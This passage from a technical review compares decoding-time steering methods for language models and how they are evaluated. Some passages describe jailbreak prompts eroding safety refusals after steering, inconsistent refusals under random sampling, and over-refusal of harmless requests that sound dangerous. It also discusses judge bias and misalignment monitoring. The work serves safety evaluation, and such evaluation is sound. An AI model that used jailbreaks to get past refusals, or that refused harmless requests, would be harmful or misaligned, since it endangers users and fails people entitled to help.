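BACo took 22.9 seconds per answer, compared with 9.8 for the aligned model alone, and used nearly twice the memory. Asking one model for ten different answers in the same conversation took 90.5 seconds per answer. At settings that strongly favour variety, BACo sometimes stops too early, as when one of ten jokes ended after "Here's one for ya."

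### Penalising words already used

A decoder can also penalize tokens that are already common in the text generated so far. Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023) tried this in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, using GPT-3 to write training examples for eight text classifiers. After each batch of 20 examples, they counted the tokens in the dataset so far and lowered the logits of the 100 most frequent. The penalty was 7.5 times the token's percentage share of the dataset, capped at 7.5. It roughly halved the odds of a token that made up 0.1% of the dataset, and divided the odds by about 1,800 for a token that made up 1% or more.

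Penalising words made the examples more varied, but more of them no longer matched their labels. A positive film review is harder to write when "great" is one of the penalised words. Raising the temperature to 1.3 also increased variety and caused fewer wrong labels. When both methods were combined, correcting every wrong label made the resulting classifiers 14.4 percentage points more accurate. Even without corrections, either method on its own produced better classifiers than data written at a temperature of 0.3.

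Methods that count tokens treat a word the same way in every context. *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026) describes a newer method, Avoidance Decoding, which instead penalises tokens that would make the text similar to earlier outputs. It measures similarity using hidden states and sentence embeddings.

### What temperature can and can't do

Temperature reliably affects vocabulary. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compares generated English and Czech texts with human ones. Vocabulary within a text was at least as rich at a temperature of 1 as at 0 in every case but one. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) found too little word variety at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7, close to human levels at 1.0, and nonsense at 1.1 to 1.3.

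Raising the temperature affects the variety of meanings less predictably than the variety of words. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that intermediate temperatures generally gave the most varied meanings within a run. At a temperature of 2, some models wrote fragmented text, which can vary the words without adding ideas.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. In the 14 models they tested, probability is concentrated on a few good tokens, with a long tail that mixes good and bad ones. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 90%, ten good alternatives share 5%, and 5,000 bad tokens share the other 5%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the good alternatives' total probability from 5% to only 8%, but the bad tokens' total from 5% to 65%.

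In this example, a cut-off just below the good alternatives would solve the problem. But in real models, good and bad tokens are mixed together in the ranking, so any cut-off either loses some good tokens or admits some bad ones. The losses also multiply with each step, so a decoder that keeps 90% of the good continuations at each of 20 steps can reach only 12% of the good full sequences.

When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics or coding, the best temperature also depends on the number of answers sampled. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, calculated the ideal mix of temperatures for solving a problem at least once in K attempts. This mix did about 10% better than any single fixed temperature for at least some values of K. Choosing one temperature to suit K recovered much of that advantage.

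Changing the language a model reasons in can also vary its answers. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that mixing languages at a temperature of 1.0 gave about as much variety as using English at 2.0. It also applied the method to questions where answers should reflect different cultures, one of the few attempts to vary viewpoints as well as wording.

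### Does min-p help?

Min-p sampling keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's, the same rule as the plausibility cut-off in contrastive decoding. Because it only removes tokens, it can't add options at a given temperature. It is meant to filter out nonsense so that users can raise the temperature safely.

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalysed the human ratings from the paper that introduced min-p, including the third of the scores that paper had left out. The reanalysis compared min-p with ordinary sampling and top-p in 12 tests of quality or variety. After correction for the number of tests, min-p was significantly better in one test, which measured quality. *Control the Temperature* (2025) also found that min-p, top-p, top-k and similar methods usually follow the same trade-off between variety and quality,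 with no clear winner.

Even at high temperatures, min-p leaves answers similar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested it on 100 open-ended prompts at a temperature of 2, and 61% of pairs of answers from the same model had a similarity above 0.8. In Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues' baseline, 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also exceeded 0.8, so the repetition is real but smaller than the 61% suggests. On a larger Llama model, Wang and colleagues found that 15% of BACo's results had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p at the same quality.

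Rewording the prompt is simpler than any of these methods. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors, sometimes telling them to avoid clichés or the most obvious answer. Among the answers the researchers could classify, the strongest rewordings cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that was not statistically significant.

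### Does variety bring unsafe text back?

Alignment training removes some answers because they are harmful, so restoring variety might bring them back. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but their experiments measure variety and quality, not safety. Nobody appears to have measured how often BACo complies with harmful requests.

BACo may be less safe than the aligned model alone, because the base model contributes most at the start of answers, where safety training has often had its largest effect. Qi and colleagues made unaligned models much safer by starting their replies with a full refusal phrase, but BACo guarantees only one token from the aligned model. If that token is "I", the base model can continue with either a refusal or an answer.

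Even ordinary random sampling makes a model's safety behavior less consistent. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examines how changing the random seed and temperature exposes inconsistent refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a model that refused a harmful request in one sample and made racist comments about international students in another.

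Sampling several answers to a request raises the chance that at least one is harmful. A useful test of BACo would therefore be to sample ten answers to each harmful request at several values of γ and count the requests with at least one harmful answer.

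## How the methods and their parts are tested

A steering system has up to four parts. The scorer rates the options, the combination rule turns the ratings into new probabilities, the trigger determines which steps to steer, and the search procedure determines how many continuations to generate and which to keep. Most studies compare one complete system with another, so when one performs better, readers can't tell which part was responsible.

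### Changing one part at a time

Suppose an older system makes 70% of replies harmless, and a newer one with a different scorer and a different rule makes 85% harmless. These two results alone don't show how much each change contributed. If the old scorer with the new rule gave 66%, and the new scorer with the old rule gave 84%, nearly all the improvement would come from the scorer, and the new rule would make results worse when used with the old scorer.

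Einbinder and colleagues came close to isolating the rule. They tested their value filter, the tilt, ARGS and CARDS with the same scorer and 40 candidates per token, running each method at five strengths. This design meant that some rivals differed from their published versions. The original ARGS used an ordinary reward model, and the original CARDS accepted or rejected whole segments rather than single tokens. The filter's lead therefore shows that it makes better use of this scorer, but not that it would beat the original CARDS.

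To isolate the scorer's effect, Hu and colleagues kept the tilt, the training data and the reward model fixed and changed only the training loss. They then kept the best scorer and changed only the trigger. Their comparison of search methods is less controlled, because best-of-n and block search sampled from the 40 most likely tokens, while token steering used the top 10. The researchers also ranked complete answers with the small trained scorer, although the 8-billion-parameter reward model used to train it was available. Their best-of-8 may therefore be weaker than usual.

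Neither study tested different combinations of the parts. Hu and colleagues suggest that steering every token does harm because the scorer is noisy. If so, the best intervention rate should be higher with a better scorer. An experiment could check this by testing two scorers, each at several intervention rates.

### When the grader also taught the scorer

Einbinder and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B both to label the replies that trained their scorer, up to 120,000 per dataset, and to judge the results. If the model labels some kinds of harmful reply as safe, the scorer learns the same error. Steering then does nothing to avoid those replies, and the judge counts them as successes.

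A judge's errors don't always exaggerate the benefit, though. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct a judge's figures with a sample that people have also labelled. Let q₁ be the share of safe replies that the judge calls safe, and q₀ the share of harmful replies that it calls harmful. If the true share of safe replies is θ, the judge reports

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

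and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In a balanced sample of 280 replies, the judge's labels differed from those of Einbinder and colleagues on 24. Suppose that half the sample was truly harmful and that the judge's 24 errors were all harmful replies that it labeled harmless. Then the judge labels every harmless reply correctly (q₁ = 1) and 83% of harmful ones (q₀ = 0.83). On HH-RLHF, the reported share of harmless replies rises from 84% to 94%. Corrected for these errors, it would rise from 81% to 93%, a gain of 12 percentage points instead of 10.

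Steering may change the judge's error rate. If the harmful replies that remain after steering are mostly the kind the judge misses, the judge might catch only half of them. The true share of safe replies would then be 88%, and the gain would shrink from 12 points to 7. To rule this out, people need to label both steered and unsteered replies.

Human labels contain errors too, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that these errors carry over into the corrected scores. In this case the researchers did the labelling themselves, after rewording the judge's instructions to improve agreement, so the agreement rate may be slightly too high.

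All the rival methods used the same scorer, so the overlap probably affects the reported level of safety more than the ranking, though it could still favour whichever method follows the scorer most closely. As a partial check, a separate reward model also graded the replies, and the filter again had the best trade-off between reward and similarity to the base model.

Hu and colleagues used different reward models for training and grading, but both come from the Skywork-V2 series. For the Llama base models, the scorer also started out as a Skywork reward model. GPT-4o graded some of the set-ups too, which gives a rough idea of how much this overlap matters. On harmful requests with Llama-3.2-3B, steering every token closed 90% of the gap between the unsteered and instruct models when graded by Skywork, but 53% when graded by GPT-4o. On general instructions with Qwen3-4B, only the Skywork grade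 rose noticeably. On general instructions with Llama, steering closed about 60% of the gap under both graders.

Some of the disagreement may have another cause, because GPT-4o's instructions asked for an overall grade that included creativity and detail. Still, *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on text written by the judge itself or a related model. The bias score was 23.6% when the judge had written the training text, 8.9% when another model from the same series had, and 2.8% when a model from a different series in the same family had. Those judges were language models rather than reward models, but the results suggest that switching to another model in the series reduces the bias without removing it.

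A GPT judge may be biased toward other GPT models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their own families, even after allowing for quality, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

The best remedy is to use two unrelated graders, train one scorer on each grader's labels, and have both graders assess both systems. If each system gets a higher score from the grader whose labels trained its scorer than from the other grader, the difference estimates the bias.

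### How small a difference a test can detect

Many of these experiments use 100 to 500 prompts. The table gives the smallest true difference between two methods that a test of each size would detect four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level.

| Prompts per method | Both shares near 90% | Both shares near 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 12 points | 20 points |
| 200 | 8 points | 14 points |
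| 500 | 5 points | 9 points |

Einbinder and colleagues used 500 prompts for their main comparisons, but the standard errors in their noise test imply about 200. Helpfulness on HH-RLHF fell from 50% at the loosest setting to 42% at the strictest, also in a test of about 200 prompts. On its own, this 8-point difference could be due to chance. Helpfulness also fell in runs that drew 10, 20 or 80 candidates instead of 40, which makes a real decline more likely, although these runs may have used the same prompts.

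The figures in the table assume that the two sets of results are independent. When both methods answer the same prompts, a paired test uses only the prompts where the verdicts on their replies differ. If the verdicts differ on 5% of 500 prompts, this test can detect a difference of about 3 percentage points. Paired tests suit methods like the value filter, which leaves many replies unchanged.

Readers can also mistake the shaded bands in Hu and colleagues' charts for the standard error of the average. The bands show half a standard deviation across replies, which is about nine times the standard error for the full test set of 330 harmful requests.

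### Testing for side effects

The most direct way to test what else steering has changed is to measure how similar the steered reply is to the unsteered one. Einbinder and colleagues did this by comparing embeddings. High similarity isn't always good, because a harmful reply is supposed to change, so they also reported safe and unsafe cases separately. The rival methods lost similarity and helpfulness on safe cases, while the filter lost little. The methods did about equally well on unsafe cases. A second unsteered sample would be a useful baseline because it would show how much replies differ by chance.

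Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, provide a model for a fuller set of tests. They studied a different kind of steering, the editing of hidden states. Their aim was to make models answer harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They then checked for three kinds of side effect:

- General: does the model still write fluently and do as well on tests of knowledge and maths?
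- Control: does it still refuse plainly harmful requests?
- Robustness: does it still refuse them when a jailbreak prompt comes first?

The tests covered five methods on four models. The table shows results before and after steering with partial orthogonalisation, a method designed to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

| Model | Harmless but alarming requests answered | Safe replies to harmful requests | Safe replies with a jailbreak added |
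| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% → 100% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52% → 87% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% → 92% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35% → 55% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

Fluency and benchmark scores mostly held up, but safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of method and model. Without the jailbreak results, the methods would look safe. The jailbreak test's 2,500 cases apply the same 25 jailbreaks to the same 100 requests, so they cover less variety than 2,500 separate attacks would.

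Goyal and Daumé trace the problem to the hidden states, which are similar for a harmless request and a harmful request with a jailbreak in front of it. A push towards answering harmless requests therefore affects both. Decoding methods could have a related weakness. Einbinder and colleagues' scorer reads the base model's hidden states, so a jailbreak that makes those states resemble a harmless request's might also raise the scorer's estimates, though their experiments don't test this.

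The same framework applies in reverse to a decoder that aims to reduce harm. The control test then checks for needless refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Einbinder and colleagues' helpfulness score can't replace this test, because their judge marks a refusal to help with a crime as unhelpful. To test robustness, the attacker should be able to try prompts against the steered system, since attacks designed for the base model may miss weaknesses that steering introduces.

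### What steering costs per token

The computation that methods use is easiest to compare in passes, where one pass is the work the base model does to process one token. Ordinary decoding takes one pass per token. Processing a token with a smaller model counts as a fraction of a pass, in proportion to the model's size.

| Method | Extra passes per token | Extra memory | Wait before the first word |
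| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banned or penalised tokens | Almost none | Almost none | None |
| Proxy tuning, 70B with two 7B models | 0.2 | 20% | Two small models read the prompt |
| DeRa or AAD | 1 | 100% | A second full-size model reads the prompt |
| Tilt with 10 candidates, full-size scorer | 10 | 100% | The scorer reads the prompt |
| Same, on 20% of tokens | 2 to 3 | 100% | The scorer reads the prompt |
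| Tilt with 10 candidates, scorer one-twentieth the size | 0.5 | 5% | A small scorer reads the prompt |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, 8 candidates | 7, plus scoring | Scorer and 8 drafts | One block |
| Best-of-8 | 7, plus scoring | Reward model and 8 drafts | The whole answer |

These estimates are based on how each method works. The memory column includes the weights of any extra models but not the working memory that every draft needs. Sparse steering takes slightly more compute than the two passes Hu and colleagues count, because the scorer still has to process the tokens it didn't rate.

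The wait matters most in chat. At 50 tokens per second, a 256-token answer takes about five seconds to write. With best-of-8, the user sees nothing during that time, even if all eight drafts run in parallel. With blocks of 32 tokens, the first words appear after about 0.6 seconds.

The value filter slows decoding more when it rejects more tokens. If it accepts the first token, it adds almost no work, because the forward pass that produces the hidden state for scoring also produces the next prediction. On HH-RLHF with 40 candidates, decoding ran at 69 tokens per second at the loosest setting, 62 at a middle setting and 45 at the strictest.

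Decoding time isn't proportional to the number of passes, since a GPU can often score ten candidates together in much less than ten times the time for one. Published slowdowns therefore depend heavily on the software and hardware. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), which mixes the predictions of models with different vocabularies, reports a slowdown of 4.6 to 6.6 times and gives the same range for proxy tuning. The original proxy tuning study measured much smaller slowdowns. ALIGNBEAM also has a faster setting that takes about twice as long as normal decoding and keeps about 80% of the safety benefit.

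In Hu and colleagues' study, the reduction in sampling time also doesn't match the reduction in passes. Adding sparse steering to best-of-n cut passes by a factor of three to six and sampling time by a factor of up to 19. Part of that speed-up probably comes from how they ran the two methods.

### Fair comparisons with fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning costs more at the start and less per answer. *HyperAlign* (2026), a study of image generators, adds the two together:

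total time = training time + time per prompt × number of prompts

The paper's own method takes 8 GPU-hours to train and then about 3 seconds per prompt. A competing method needs no training but takes about 4 minutes per prompt, so the trained method takes less total time after roughly 120 prompts.

For text, the total compute should also include training the scorer. Hu and colleagues trained each scorer within a few hours on one GPU, using LoRA, which also works for fine-tuning the base model. If fine-tuning takes no longer than training a scorer, it uses less compute than steering from the first answer. If it takes 50 GPU-hours longer and steering adds two GPU-seconds per answer, the two methods use the same compute after 90,000 answers. Steering is easier to justify when traffic is low or when developers need to adjust the steering strength often.

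The methods compared should also use the same amount of compute per answer. Hu and colleagues compared steered base models, which used several forward passes per token, with instruct models, which used one. The comparison would be fairer if the instruct models wrote a few answers and kept the best.

A developer could also fine-tune the baseline model for the number of attempts it will have in use. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) does this for tasks where one success is enough. Its theory predicts that a model trained for four attempts overtakes one trained for a single attempt once both get two attempts, and that a model trained for 16 overtakes the one trained for four once both get eight.

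### Access and commercial use

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all limit the access that outside users need to steer individual tokens. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude. The interface ignores logit bias and requests for token probabilities, so an application that tries to ban a word gets text generated without the ban and no error message. Claude 4.7 and later models also reject temperatures below 1. The interface returns only one answer per request, so best-of-n needs n separate requests.

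OpenAI still lists more controls in its chat interface, including a logit bias from −100 to 100, the probabilities of up to 20 tokens per position, and up to 128 answers per request. However, requests for the probabilities have failed on its reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, users can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If these requests also fail on those two models, users can't get the probabilities by turning reasoning off.

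Google has also restricted access to token probabilities. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. A later reply to J_Kvt's post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, confirmed that Gemini 3 models no longer return them and that this is intentional.

Some steering during decoding is in commercial use. OpenAI and Anthropic offer structured outputs, which guarantee that a reply follows a given format. Software usually enforces such a format with a mask. Anthropic also mentions a text watermark that may be missing if a request changes the temperature or top-p, which suggests that the watermark depends on how the model samples tokens.

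OpenAI's documented safety controls include a moderation model that developers can use to score or block a reply. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also monitors for misalignment in the background and raises alerts when necessary. None of these controls reweights tokens by their predicted harm, though a company could do this privately with its own models.

For open-weight models, Einbinder and colleagues have released a vLLM version of their filter. It runs faster than their research code. Its speed was similar at the loosest and strictest settings but fell as the number of candidates increased.
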